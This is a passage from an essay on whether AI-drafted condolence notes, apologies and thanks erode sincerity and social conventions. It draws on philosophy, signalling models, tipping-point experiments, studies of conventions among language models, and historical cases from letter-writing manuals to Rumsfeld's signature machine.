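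"How lovely to see you", said at the door of a party, usually fails the fourth condition, because the host would say it to anyone. "I have been thinking of you all week", written in a condolence letter, is harder to classify. It is a factual claim, and the mourner would like to know whether it is true, but kindness gives the writer a strong reason to say it either way.

Seana Shiffrin offers a better test for such cases in *Speech Matters* (2014). She argues that people can know one another's minds in any detail only if they can speak and be taken at their word, and that lying abuses this way of knowing each other. The need to be taken at one's word does not come from custom. But she also describes "suspended contexts", such as fiction and some polite exchanges, in which the usual presumption that speakers mean what they say does not apply. A guest who praises a dull dinner need not be lying,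 if everyone can tell that the occasion calls for praise and there is a good reason to suspend the presumption.

Custom can thus move a form of words into or out of a suspended context. "Dear" at the head of a letter to the tax office no longer suggests affection. If "I have been thinking of you all week" became a similar formula, the friend could write it without deceiving anyone, provided that readers, and not only senders, understood it as a formula. But a friend who really had been thinking of her all week would then need other words to tell her so, and those would work only as long as they did not become a formula too.

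### Thanks and form letters

If a charity receives ten thousand small donations and sends every donor the same printed letter of thanks, few will mind. They gave to a cause, they want to know that the money arrived, and they recognise the letter as a form. But if the charity's director sent the same letter, with "donation" changed to "help", to a neighbour who had sat up with her dying mother for a week, he would be right to feel insulted. Even if the letter were just as warm and every word of it true, he had helped her personally, and she should have thanked him personally.

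Weirich thinks a form letter or a chatbot's letter can lack part of the act it is meant to perform. Writing a thank-you note is itself a way of appreciating someone, so if nobody writes it, some of the appreciation never takes place. A letter can also fall short when the sender did write it. Weirich imagines someone who writes a love letter, breaks up with the partner, and sends the same letter to the next partner. The writer felt what the letter says, but about somebody else. Using a formula is not in itself the fault. Weirich points out that social scripts are to some extent unavoidable, and that a taboo on visible scripts is hard on neurodivergent people, who may find explicit ones easier.

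Personal acknowledgment therefore seems to require that one person think about another and let them know it, which neither printed forms nor recycled letters do. Much of the rest depends on custom, including which favours call for a letter and which for a nod, and whether an assistant may sign on someone's behalf. Recipients also rely on custom to interpret a form. The donors are content with one partly because they know that charities send forms to everybody.

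*Civility and Disappointment*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, describes a Confucian view that outward behaviour shapes inner attitudes as well as expressing them. Xunzi compared civil conduct to a whetstone that sharpens a blade. On the same view, mourning rituals give people a shared way to structure their grief. If so, the custom of writing to the bereaved may deepen sympathy as well as express it, because it makes a busy person stop and think about the person who died. The article supports this view mainly with philosophy and a general appeal to social psychology, so the effect of writing such letters is plausible but not established.

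### Jamie and Kia

In *Second-Person Authenticity and the Mediating Role of AI*, the philosopher Davide Battisti (2025) gives the fullest argument that some messages must come from a particular person. Battisti imagines that Jamie is quarrelling by text with a partner, Kia. Jamie pastes the messages into ChatGPT, reviews the replies it generates and sends them to Kia. The replies are better than anything Jamie could have written, but they match Jamie's intentions perfectly. Kia is persuaded, and they make peace. Many people would still feel that Jamie has done something wrong, and Battisti considers three explanations for this.

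Jamie hid the use of ChatGPT, which is the obvious explanation for Kia's unhappiness, but Kia might still be unhappy if Jamie had been open about it. People sometimes hide what they are doing because it is already wrong, as when a student hides a cheat sheet in an exam, and in those cases the secrecy does not explain why it is wrong.

Jamie may have been lazy, but some people are so good at making up after a quarrel that it takes them hardly any effort, and nobody holds this against them. Working with ChatGPT may also take as much effort as writing unaided.

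Or perhaps Jamie did not care enough about the relationship. That may be true of some people who use ChatGPT this way, but others use it because they are unsure of their words and anxious to get them right. For someone who used to walk away from every argument, using it could even be a sign of commitment.

Battisti claims only that these explanations are incomplete, which is all his method supports. He removes one fault at a time and finds that some unease remains. A critic could ask how much unease would remain if Jamie had been open, hard-working and devoted all at once. When discussing effort, Battisti says that good intentions and full disclosure could make Jamie's behaviour appropriate all things considered.

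His own explanation begins with authenticity. Philosophers usually understand this as being true to oneself, but Kia has no access to Jamie's "true self" and so can hardly demand that Jamie conform to it. Battisti therefore defines a second-person authenticity, which the other person in the relationship assesses. It has two necessary conditions:

- **(a)** The agent is the author of the action, and goes through the thinking and feeling needed to bring it about.
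- **(b)** The action is consistent with the agent's practical identity, meaning the patterns of thought, behaviour and reaction that the partner has come to know.

Condition (b) allows people to change. If a shy man takes acting classes and gradually becomes more outgoing, his partner can follow the change and still recognise him. Jamie fails this condition because Jamie could not have produced the messages. If Jamie had given ChatGPT all the couple's past conversations, so that it wrote just as Jamie writes, the messages might satisfy (b). But Jamie would still fail (a), because Jamie would not have worked out what to say or how to say it.

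Authenticity matters only for some tasks. Battisti imagines that he has agreed to mow the lawn but is bad at it, so he pays a gardener. His partner is pleased, because all she wanted was a mown lawn. Then her sister dies. He is bad at comforting people too, so he pays a psychologist to console her. The psychologist may do it much better, but Battisti has failed in his duty, because his partner wanted *him* to console her. He calls the first duty an outcome-based obligation and the second an authenticity-based obligation, which a particular person must carry out. Apologising is also an authenticity-based obligation. After a quarrel, Kia needs to find out whether her bond with Jamie is intact, and she cannot judge this from messages that ChatGPT composed.

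One objection is that people have always asked friends, relatives and therapists how to resolve a quarrel, and few think this wrong. ChatGPT might even be preferable, since Kia may not want Jamie's friends to know their business. Battisti replies that whether such help is a problem depends on what kind it is. A friend who asks questions until Jamie understands the quarrel still leaves Jamie to make the apology, and ChatGPT could be used in the same way. Correcting grammar is also different from writing the message, and translation may help a couple who don't share a first language. But a friend who tells Jamie exactly what to write raises the same problem as ChatGPT writing the message, and Battisti suggests that people should perhaps judge such help more severely than they do. He adds that AI makes the problem more serious because it is cheap, always available and unlikely to refuse.

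The reply is consistent, but it means criticising something that many couples apparently accept. This is awkward for Battisti, because he also says that what falls into each class depends on "the reasonable mutual expectations of the partners". One couple may think anyone competent can help with exam revision, while another thinks the partner must do it. If Jamie and Kia both expect friends to help with apologies, neither obviously breaks an obligation by accepting that help. The same is true of ChatGPT if both expect each other to use it.

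Couples mostly pick up such expectations from parents, friends, films and what everyone around them seems to do, and seldom negotiate them from scratch. To that extent, authenticity-based obligations depend on convention. A general change in habits could therefore shift the line between what partners must do themselves, such as consoling each other, and what they can delegate, such as mowing the lawn, without any couple deciding to move it.

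Battisti could resist by stressing the word "reasonable". He says that outsourcing certain tasks would undermine the foundation of a relationship, so he might call an expectation unreasonable if it had that effect, however many people shared it. But then the obligation would rest on the foundation of the relationship rather than on what the partners expect. He does not clearly separate the two kinds of obligation or say which consideration prevails when they conflict.

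Expectations can probably change which acts a partner must perform in person more easily than they can remove the need for such acts. If Kia came to assume that ChatGPT wrote every apology she received by text, she could stop judging Jamie by texts and wait until Jamie came home. If neither partner needed to do anything in person, the couple would find it hard to explain why they wanted each other and not someone else. Friends have similar alternatives. For example, the man who copied out his condolences could still have gone to the funeral.

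## Models of how mass use could undo or replace a convention

If chatbots came to write most condolence notes, friends might go to more funerals instead, send more notes than ever, or stop bothering with either. Models help to work out what each change would require. A modeller makes simplified assumptions about what people want and know, then calculates what such people would do. This can show that a few assumptions are enough to produce a result, which is most useful when the result is surprising. It cannot show that real friends fit the assumptions, and modellers can often get the result they want by choosing the right numbers.

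### Which of Lewis's conditions could fail

Under Lewis's definition, writing one's own condolences is a convention only while people do it, expect one another to do it, and prefer to do it as long as others do. Easy access to AI writing could make all three conditions fail, though probably not at the same time.

People may first lose their preference for following the convention when others do. Writing a condolence note unaided takes perhaps half an hour, some of it uncomfortable. Before chatbots, a man who wanted to avoid this could buy a printed card or send nothing, but the mourner would notice. Now he can send a note from a chatbot that she cannot tell from one he wrote himself. He may still want everyone else to write their own, but he would rather be the exception. A Lewis convention requires that nobody have this preference. Many people will still prefer to write their own notes,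 because they would feel guilty otherwise or because writing makes them think about the person who died.

Conformity can then fall a long way before expectations do, because people rarely see each other drafting. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) reports that people form overly positive impressions of others from their written messages, even though generative AI is widely used.

Expectations may fail more suddenly, for instance when a few friends admit that they have been using chatbots to write their condolence notes. A mourner who no longer assumes that people write their own notes may think no better of those who do. Those people then have less reason to continue, and conformity falls further. Common knowledge can fail separately from expectations. Each member of a circle might guess that most of the others use chatbots, but suppose that the others still believe people write their own letters.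 They would all then keep up an appearance that none of them needed, like the landlords who misjudged each other's views on unmarried couples.

Chatbots also show an alternative to people who, like the isolated speakers in Burge's example, had never imagined one. Seeing it might persuade them that their practice was only a convention, though it would not break the convention.

Lewis's conditions determine whether a convention exists at a given moment. How fast it would fail and what would come next depend on what people gain and lose by continuing to follow it.

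### A note that anyone can afford

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence showed how to analyse costly signals, acts that are informative because they are harder or more expensive for people who lack the quality they show. Suppose being thought caring is worth 5 to anyone. Writing a note takes effort equivalent to 2 for a caring sender and 8 for an indifferent one, who struggles to find anything to write about a man he never thinks of. The mourner knows that sixty of her hundred acquaintances care and forty do not, but she does not know which ones. If she is 60 per cent sure that someone cares, that person gains 60 per cent of 5, which is 3. A chatbot then reduces the effort of writing a note to 0.5 for everyone.

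| | Caring sender | Indifferent sender |
|---|---|---|
| Writes, before AI | 5 − 2 = 3 | 5 − 8 = −3 |
| Stays silent, before AI | 0 | 0 |
| Uses AI while a note still proves care | 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 | 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 |
| Uses AI once everyone sends a note | 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 | 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 |

Before AI, only acquaintances who care write, so the mourner can take every note as proof of care. Once the effort of writing a note falls to 0.5, an indifferent acquaintance gains 4.5 by sending one, and soon everyone does. The mourner then learns nothing from a note. She already knew that 60 of her 100 acquaintances care, so she thinks each sender is 60% likely to care, and no less likely than that. This fits an experiment in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025), which found that readers treat AI-labelled thanks and apologies as weaker evidence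 of warmth but not as evidence of coldness.

The caring senders are worse off too. The chatbot saves each of them 1.5 in effort, but their payoff falls from 3 to 2.5. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) makes the same point with a game about email, in which a tool that saves its user effort can leave the user worse off.

The same numbers allow another stable result, in which nobody sends a note and nobody thinks worse of anyone for it. Each acquaintance then gets 3 for doing nothing, provided that the mourner doesn't take an unexpected note as strong evidence of care. So people who have cheap notes face a coordination problem much like the one between the two neighbours on the path, and either outcome can sustain itself once everyone expects it. (The example counts only what the mourner learns. If she finds kind words comforting whoever composed them,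 she has a reason to prefer the outcome with notes.)

In this simple version, silence already proves indifference before AI, because everyone who cares writes. In reality, some people who care also fail to write. Suppose that 20 of the 60 who care are so busy, or so bad with words, that a note would take them 6 units of effort, and that 5 of the 40 who are indifferent do not mind what anybody thinks of them.

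In this example, 60 of a mourner's 100 friends care about her. Before AI, 40 of them write to her, all of whom care. The other 20 who care are too overwhelmed to write, so there is a one in three chance that a silent friend cares. With AI, 95 friends send notes, and the 5 who stay silent care about neither her nor her opinion. A note now means there is a 63 per cent chance that the sender cares, barely more than the 60 per cent she would assume without one, while silence means that the friend certainly does not care.

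The duty to send something may therefore become stronger just as the note loses its meaning. A friend who stays silent no longer has an excuse, so his silence will hurt the mourner more than it would have before. This strengthens the duty even on the deflationary view, because he has a reason not to hurt her that doesn't depend on any norm. The effect would be weaker if she knew people who refuse to use chatbots on principle, because their silence would remain ambiguous.

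### Visiting instead

Friends could also prove that they care by doing something that AI does not make easier. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* lists three qualities that make a signal look costly: it is hard to fake, other people can verify it, and it involves some sacrifice. A visit has all three. In the simple version with 60 caring acquaintances, suppose that a visit costs a caring person 3 and an indifferent one 9, and that people visit instead of writing.

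The first caring person to visit gets 5 − 3 = 2, less than the 2.5 she would get from sending a chatbot's note, so nobody starts visiting for the sake of reputation. But each caring person who visits for whatever reason lowers the share of caring people among those who only send notes. Once 20 have switched, 40 of the remaining 80 care, and a note brings its sender 2.5 − 0.5 = 2, the same as a visit. After one more person switches, every remaining caring friend is better off visiting. People then take anyone who sends only a note to be indifferent, and the custom of sending notes collapses.

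If only 30 of the 100 acquaintances cared, a chatbot's note would bring 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, and those who cared would visit straight away. Visits thus replace notes more easily where fewer people care. This odd result comes from assuming that people visit the bereaved to be thought caring, when most presumably visit because they care.

Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, analyses a more general model of this kind, about job applicants. Applicants have high or low ability, and can signal it through a written application, which AI can help with, and through stronger evidence such as a supervised work trial. When AI makes imitation easier, able applicants may have to write much better applications to stand out. This extra work may outweigh the work AI saves, leaving society worse off even when employers can still identify every able applicant. Outcomes in which both groups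 send the same signals persist when the burden of standing out exceeds the benefit, as it does for the first friend to visit. Galdin and Silbert (2025) argue in *Making Talk Cheap* that cover letters are a real case of this kind of signal losing value.

Vaccari assumes that ability reduces the effort of the work trial more than that of the written application. The corresponding assumption, that affection reduces the effort of a visit more than that of a letter, is doubtful. A devoted friend who lives abroad or uses a wheelchair may find it harder to visit than an indifferent neighbour would. If visits replaced letters, mourners might get better at recognising affection from people who live nearby and have time to visit, but worse at recognising it from everyone else.

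### How many people it takes

The tipping point of 20 visitors in 100 comes entirely from invented payoffs. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) looked for one among real people in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, a computer paired the members of a group at random and showed both partners the same face, and each typed a name for it. Partners earned money if they typed the same name and lost money otherwise. Participants saw only their own choices and their partners', and did not know the size of their group.

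Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then brought in confederates who always used a different one. In five groups the confederates made up 21 per cent or less of the members, and by the last round an average of only 6 per cent of the other members were using the new name. In the other five groups they made up 25 to 31 per cent, and most of the others adopted the new name every time. In one pair of groups, the group that switched had only one more confederate than the group that did not.

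The model that Centola and colleagues fitted to their results shows how a committed quarter of a group can change the convention that the other three quarters follow. In the model, people remember roughly their last twelve meetings and choose the name that would have matched the most partners. A person therefore switches if at least seven of those twelve partners used the new name. With random meetings, this happens to only about one person in 1,500 when the committed minority is 15 per cent, but to about one in 70 when it is 25 per cent. Each person who switches, even temporarily, makes others more likely to switch. Converts accumulate above the tipping point, but below it they switch back to the old name faster than new ones appear.

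Centola and colleagues do not consider 25 per cent a universal figure. Their model gives a lower threshold for people with shorter memories, and earlier estimates for other conventions ranged from 10 to 40 per cent. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) reports simulations in which the tipping point also depends on who meets whom and how much people move around. Centola and colleagues also point out that their payments strongly favoured matching, while people outside a laboratory may be emotionally attached to what they already do. When they added a bias towards the old convention to their model, the minority needed was only slightly larger, but that bias may not capture how people feel about mourning customs.

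Condolence notes differ from this game in two other ways. First, a confederate's choice was visible to the partner, whereas someone who secretly sends chatbot notes causes no visible mismatch. Secret users therefore put no direct pressure on anyone else's habits, however many of them there are. People who openly say that they let a chatbot write their notes are more like the confederates. Second, a player who kept to the old name lost money whenever she met a confederate, but a woman who writes her own letters loses nothing merely because her friends do not write theirs. The experiment is good evidence that a convention can look secure until shortly before it flips, but it does not provide a threshold for letters.

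### Conventions among language models

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli ran a similar game with language models in place of people. They used groups of 24 copies of the same model. In each round two copies picked a letter from a list of ten, gaining 100 points for a match and losing 50 for a mismatch. Each copy had a record of its last five rounds but was not told that it belonged to a group. With each of the four models tested, the copies settled on a single letter, in three cases by the fifteenth round. Groups as large as 200 also did so.

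Some letters won more often than others, even when individual copies had no preference at the start. When choosing between Q and M, a copy of Llama 3.1 with no history picked M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. By the third round copies were picking M 56 per cent of the time, and this preference grew as they kept interacting. Testing a single copy would not reveal this. It could matter if chatbots often answered each other on people's behalf, because they might develop habits of greeting or apologising that nobody had chosen.

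The researchers also added committed minorities, as Centola had done with people. The share of committed copies needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2 to 67 per cent of the group, depending on the model and on which letter the group already used. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter even without any committed copies.

These results do not describe human groups, and Flint Ashery and colleagues say they are not using the models as stand-ins for people. The four models are now old, partners were paired at random, and no participant had an emotional stake in which letter was chosen. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raise a more basic objection. The models may have been trained on descriptions of such games, so they may be reproducing a known result rather than forming a convention. In their *Reply* (2025), Flint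 Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli accept that this is a real concern for some experiments, but deny that it rules out studying dynamics that emerge among the models.

Later tests partly support both sides. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran twelve small models and found that ten formed conventions. For five of these, copies of the model agreed from the first exchange, always on the first name in the list, which looks more like a shared habit than a negotiation. When each copy saw the list in a different order, those five still reached agreement, but took 75 to 129 exchanges, so some negotiation did occur. Whether a model could identify the experiment did not predict its behaviour. Bin Tareaf could estimate tipping points for only seven models, and none fell between 21 and 25 per cent, where Centola's human groups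 had tipped.

Groups that mix people and AI are closer to the case of mass AI use. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, had groups of 24 describe the same abstract shape in random pairs for 40 rounds, rewarding partners whose sentences were similar. When AI agents filled an eighth of the places, the final descriptions were 8 per cent more alike than in an all-human group. When agents filled a third, the descriptions were 23 per cent less alike. At three quarters the group agreed well again, but it used the agents' vocabulary, which included words like "triangle" and "square" rather than the "rabbit" and "sit" found where people had led. People in the groups with the most agents were also less happy with the description they ended up using.

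This evidence is suggestive but thin. The study tested one group for each share of agents, all the agents came from one family of models, and the group with the most agents had only six people in it. By contrast, *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) found that pairs of people and pairs of models developed a shared way of describing things, but mixed pairs did not. Perhaps people give way to a group of agents when they would not give way to one. In both studies the AI was also itself a participant, whereas a person who asks a chatbot for a condolence note can still change the draft. The risk for letters is that people accept such drafts so often that the chatbot's phrases become customary.

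### From new tools to new duties

The models so far hold people's preferences fixed and change only their costs or the people they interact with. Technology can also change what people think they owe each other. Danaher and Sætra (2023), in *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, identify six ways this happens. They describe changes in moral beliefs and practices, and leave open whether what is really right ever changes. The last column of the table below applies their mechanisms to attentiveness, sincerity and personal acknowledgment.

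| What technology changes | Danaher and Sætra's example | Possible effect of AI writing |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Ventilators let doctors keep a body alive after brain death, which raised new questions about organ donation | "I didn't know what to say" stops being an excuse for not apologising |
| Costs of decisions | Contraception made sex outside marriage less risky, and then less shameful | Answering a message becomes easier than reading it, so attentiveness suffers |
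| Possible relationships | The internet connects people with distant friends | People keep up with more acquaintances, and more of them expect congratulations |
| Burdens and expectations | Email and smartphones led colleagues to expect quick replies | A week's delay in answering looks like neglect |
| Balance of power | Online shopping gave car buyers more power over dealers | Someone who writes badly can hold their own against a fluent partner |
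| Perception | Ultrasound images changed how parents see a foetus | Readers suspect any well-turned expression of feeling |

Several of these models could apply at once, and their effects could oppose each other. A shy person who can apologise well with AI's help may do so more often, while the people she apologises to believe her less. Messages that take less effort to write may also fail to save anyone time. Danaher and Sætra describe a dispute about washing machines. Some researchers say the machines freed women for careers, while others say they led families to expect cleaner clothes and so created more washing. Danaher and Sætra also mention that mobile phones removed an excuse. Being out of the house used to be reason enough for missing a call, but people with mobile phones now have to explain why they did not answer. The busy but caring friends in the signalling example lose their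 excuse in the same way.

The list of six mechanisms is better for finding possible effects than for predicting which will prevail, because almost any change in manners would fit at least one of them and Danaher and Sætra do not rank them by importance.

Hopster, Rueda and Hillenbrink (2025), in *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, reply that the list leaves out the role of concepts. Ventilators created patients whose hearts beat after their brains had stopped working, but this alone did not tell doctors what they could do. Doctors and ethicists also needed the concept of brain death, which gained ground after a Harvard committee's report in 1968. The reply distinguishes three claims of increasing strength:

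1. Concepts often carry the moral effects of technology.
2. They always do, because a change in behaviour is not a moral change until people apply a concept such as duty to it. Expecting fast replies online becomes a moral change when people start to believe in a duty to respond.
3. The concepts themselves must change as well.

Hopster and colleagues find the second claim plausible but do not fully defend any of the claims. For condolences, the important concept may be "writing to someone". If people come to say that a man has written to the bereaved when he has approved a chatbot's draft, the duty to write will survive in name but be much easier to fulfil. If they insist that he only *sent* something, that choice of word helps preserve the old duty. Hopster and colleagues accept that familiar concepts can stabilise morality in this way. It is less clear that words always have so much influence,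 since people still talk of dialling a number although most phones no longer have dials.

### Four outcomes

These models and mechanisms point to four things that could happen to a custom such as writing one's own condolences.

A convention erodes when people stop following it and nothing else serves its purpose. In the signalling example, this is the state in which nobody sends notes and nobody minds. The duty to the bereaved ends there if it was only a duty to follow the custom. But the case of the charity's form letter suggests that people also owed the bereaved some real acknowledgment, in which case everyone is failing in that duty and no longer has a customary way to fulfil it.

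Relocation means the purpose moves to a different act, such as visiting. The duty remains but now requires the new act, so a friend who sends only a note doesn't fulfill it, even if he spent all evening writing the note.

Replacement keeps the act but changes the rule for doing it properly. Mourners might stop caring who wrote the sentences and look only for a memory of the dead person that no chatbot could have supplied. Suppose that remembering something suitable and having a chatbot write it up takes a caring friend 1 unit of effort, while an indifferent friend, who would have to ask around, needs 6. Caring friends then gain 5 − 1 = 4 by sending a note and indifferent ones would lose 1, so a note again shows that the sender cares. Under this rule, the old friend who told a chatbot about the garden would have done what he should. The rule would fail if chatbots could find such details themselves,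 for instance by searching years of old messages.

A convention tightens when people demand more than before, such as a note from every acquaintance, a reply within the hour, or a letter that is longer or in the sender's handwriting. The washing machine is a precedent, if the sceptics are right that it raised standards of cleanliness.

Tightening can occur together with the other changes. A circle of friends might insist more strictly on notes while learning less from them, and rely on visits to find out who cares. Researchers therefore could not identify which changes were happening by counting messages alone. If people sent twice as many condolences, researchers would still need to ask the bereaved what they concluded from receiving one and whom they blamed for not sending one.

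## What earlier communication technologies did to letters, calls and manners

People could borrow ready-made words long before chatbots existed, and since the 1840s a series of inventions has made it easier to greet, thank or reach somebody. Each offers rough evidence of what happens to a duty when the customary way of fulfilling it becomes easier. There were no control groups, and most surviving accounts come from etiquette writers, journalists and companies with products to sell. But unlike the models, these cases involve real people who cared about their letters and calls.

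### Borrowed words

In 1741 the London printer Samuel Richardson published a book of model letters that inexperienced writers could adapt for courtship, family quarrels or bereavement. Similar manuals remained on sale until well into the twentieth century. *The New Century Standard Letter-Writer* covered business, family and love letters, with legal forms at the back. The manuals taught manners as well as phrases. J. Willis Westlake warned in his 1876 manual, excerpted in The Marginalian (2012), that "much that is conventional" goes into a letter and that nobody could write one properly without knowing the customs.

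These books saved people the trouble of finding words. The words were somebody else's, and satirists made fun of suitors who courted from a manual. But people were still expected to mean what they wrote. American etiquette advice of the early 1920s was to tell the bereaved only what one truly felt, and clumsiness and bad grammar were excused. The advice also came with sample notes for people who could think of nothing to say.

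Nobody knows how many people copied the model letters word for word. The historian Roger Chartier doubted that many buyers of cheap French manuals did, since the books were full of courtly letters that a farmer or shopkeeper would never have reason to send. He thought people may have read them for pleasure. Copying was also risky because the recipient might own the same book.

Remington brought out its first typewriter in 1874 but initially had little success. According to The Engines of Our Ingenuity, a radio series on the history of technology, typed letters reminded people of printed flyers, and good handwriting was the mark of a lady or gentleman. One man replied to his first typed letter, "I kin read writin," offended because he thought the sender had assumed he couldn't read handwriting.

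An 1898 article, summarised in Pessimists Archive's *The Prejudice Against Typewritten Letters*, predicted that typing would soon replace handwriting in social letters, as it already had in business, but the change took much longer. Etiquipedia's *Etiquette and Typed Correspondence* (2024) reprints a letter to the advice column Dear Abby from someone with arthritis who could hardly hold a pen and asked whether every typed note had to include an apology. Emily Post, the best-known American authority on manners, typed her personal letters but signed them by hand. In 2023 a reader asked the columnist Etiquetteer whether typed personal letters were acceptable and was told that the "ship has sailed". The reader still signed each letter with a good pen and added postscripts by hand.

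So people no longer had to write the whole letter by hand, only a signature and perhaps a line or two. The change was fairly painless because the typist still had to decide what to say. Readers lost the familiar handwriting and some evidence of time spent, but a typed letter could be as sincere and as much the sender's own as a handwritten one.

### Printed sentiments

In 1843 Henry Cole, a London civil servant with more friends than he had time to write to, commissioned what is usually called the first commercial Christmas card. Printed cards spared senders the composing and most of the writing, so they could greet far more people, who then felt they had to respond. In the 1970s the American sociologist Phillip Kunz and a colleague sent Christmas cards to 578 strangers, and about a fifth sent one back. Some presumably thought they had forgotten a friend, but the result suggests that a greeting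 can create an obligation between strangers even when it takes little effort to send.

Women did most of the work of sending cards. The anthropologist Micaela di Leonardo, who studied Italian-American families in California in the 1980s, included it in what she called kin work, the labour of keeping relatives in touch. Wives did kin work for their husbands' families too, and when a marriage ended, it often stopped on the man's side. Friends and relatives who received a couple's card in the wife's handwriting apparently did not feel that the husband had neglected them. Many people had therefore accepted delegated greetings for generations, though from a member of the household.

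In the early 1920s, a prominent American who received thousands of condolence messages could send printed cards to strangers, but sending one to a friend who had written personally or brought flowers was a serious insult. A handwritten "thank you" on a visiting card was enough for a friend. Someone else could address the envelope, and a son or daughter could write the note if the mourner was too ill. Printing had made it easier to thank everyone, but the duty to write to friends remained, and printed cards came to be used between strangers.

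Telegraph companies offered customers prewritten messages. Crowther (1922) thanks Western Union for its help with the chapter on telegrams in *How to Write Letters*, and by the 1930s the company was selling prepared greetings at a low flat rate. During the Second World War, Allied soldiers could cable home by picking up to three numbered phrases from a list. A family that received "all well" and "fondest love" could hardly have thought the soldier had written the phrases himself. They probably didn't mind, because the cable showed that he was alive and had thought of them, and everybody understood why he couldn't say more.

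Senders and recipients both knew where the words in printed cards and numbered phrases came from. Recipients could look for care in the choice of card, the handwritten line at the bottom, or the fact that the sender had sent anything at all.

### Rumsfeld's signature

A signature machine holds a real pen and traces a stored signature. According to The Garden Island, the owner signs a plate once, and the machine can then sign letters, photographs or baseball bats indefinitely. Autograph experts can sometimes recognise the machine's signatures because the ink flows too evenly, but a grieving parent who receives a condolence letter has no reason to check.

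In late 2004 David Hackworth, a retired US Army colonel turned journalist, reported that Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, had used such a machine to sign condolence letters to relatives of soldiers killed in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Pentagon first denied it, according to Salon (2004). Rumsfeld then admitted that he had not signed every letter himself. He said he had wanted to reach the families quickly, and promised to sign every letter from then on. The Irish Times' *Rumsfeld criticised over condolence letters* reported that more than 1,000 letters had already gone out.

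Senator Chuck Hagel, from Rumsfeld's own party, said in the Lawrence Journal-World's *Rumsfeld to sign condolence letters* that "some personal attention" was the least people could expect of Rumsfeld. A column in the same paper, *Real signature a necessary act of respect*, quoted a mother in New Hampshire who objected that the dead were not just numbers, and a father in Pennsylvania who concluded that Rumsfeld did not care. But in HMM-364's *A Marine's Father Speaks*, on a Marine helicopter squadron's website, the father of a serving Marine wrote that a letter from the defense secretary would not be worth opening. He thought families would much rather hear from the men who had served with their son. He had not lost his son, so he was imagining how he would feel.

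Politics may have made the reaction louder. The Los Angeles Times' *White House Stands By Beleaguered Rumsfeld* shows that some conservatives were demanding Rumsfeld's resignation that same week. But the relatives' complaint makes sense without the politics. Those quoted in these reports objected to the signature, not to the likelihood that staff had drafted the text. They seem to have expected a busy official to have help with the words.

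Signing by hand would have made Rumsfeld see each soldier's name, if only briefly, and this explains better than effort why the signature mattered so much. At ten seconds each, a thousand signatures take less than three hours. The machine removed the last point at which he had to attend to each death separately, while the letter still gave the impression that he had.

The same machine causes less trouble where nobody expects this kind of attention. In 2005 lawyers at the US Department of Justice concluded that a president could direct someone else to sign a bill for him, including by machine, because only his decision to approve it matters. In 2011 Barack Obama was in France when a surveillance law was about to expire, so he had the bill extending it signed by machine. Some politicians disputed whether this was constitutional, but nobody had reason to feel slighted.

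### Fewer letters

Since 1987, USPS, the American postal service, has asked a sample of households to keep a diary of their mail. The average household received 0.46 personal letters a week that year and 0.18 in 2007. By 2010 it received one about every seven weeks (Associated Press, 2011). *The Household Diary Study* (Mazzone, 2023) reports that American households received 837 million letters from friends and relatives in 2010 and 427 million in 2022. The 2022 figure works out to one letter per household about every fifteen weeks.

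Greeting cards declined less than letters. Letters per household fell by 61 per cent between 1987 and 2007, while cards fell by 30 per cent. Between 2010 and 2022 the total number of letters fell by 49 per cent and the number of cards by 39 per cent. Letters are far more personal than cards, but they also carried news, which telephones and email carry faster. A birthday or Christmas card mostly shows people that the sender has remembered them, so a faster way of sending news does not make it redundant. The figures fit the idea that people moved their conversations to other media but kept more of the ritual of sending cards.

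Denmark's national postal company, PostNord, delivered its last letter on 30 December 2025. Another company, DAO, still delivers letters throughout the country, according to *Denmark’s postal reform* by the UPU, the United Nations' postal agency. Danes sent 196 million letters in 2020 and about 90 million in 2025. Semafor's *Danish postal service stops delivering letters after 400 years* (2025) puts the peak at nearly 1.5 billion.

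Most of those letters were not between friends. Danish law has required public bodies to write to people digitally since 2014, according to The Jerusalem Post, and this alone eliminated a lot of paper mail. American totals also mix personal letters with other mail. Brookings' *Beyond the balance sheet* reports that an average household's sent and received mail fell from about 1,480 pieces in 2005 to about 620 in 2025, but the largest shift in what the mail contained came from bills and bank statements. Postal statistics also cannot show whether someone who stopped writing to a bereaved friend telephoned her instead.

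### Attention over the telephone

People on the telephone cannot show that they are listening by nodding or holding each other's gaze. The first callers had no customs to use instead, so telephone companies tried to teach them some. Ingram quotes a pledge in which AT&T's customers promised to be as courteous "as if Face to Face". *Early Telephone Etiquette* describes Bell's newspaper advertisements of 1916 to 1919, which told callers to say who they were, speak straight into the telephone and concentrate. The advertisements also told them not to slouch, smoke a cigar or put their feet on the desk.

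The telephone companies had their own interests in mind, since callers who mumbled or dawdled held up lines that other customers wanted. Some of their rules were also matters of taste. The winner of a 1910 Bell essay contest compared opening a call with "Hello!" to rushing up to a stranger's front door and shouting. People kept saying hello, and this did no harm because callers need some greeting but almost any will do.

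The sociologist Claude S. Fischer argues in *Gardez le contact!* (1990) that the telephone industry saw the telephone as a better telegraph, suited to business and short messages. In 1909 a telephone manager in Seattle listened to a sample of calls on a residential exchange, classed 30 per cent of them as "purely idle gossip", and looked for ways to reduce it. Customers chatted anyway, and the industry eventually advertised sociable calls as a reason to have a telephone. Fischer writes in *America Calling* (1992) that the telephone came to support friendships, churches and children's social lives, and relieved loneliness on farms.

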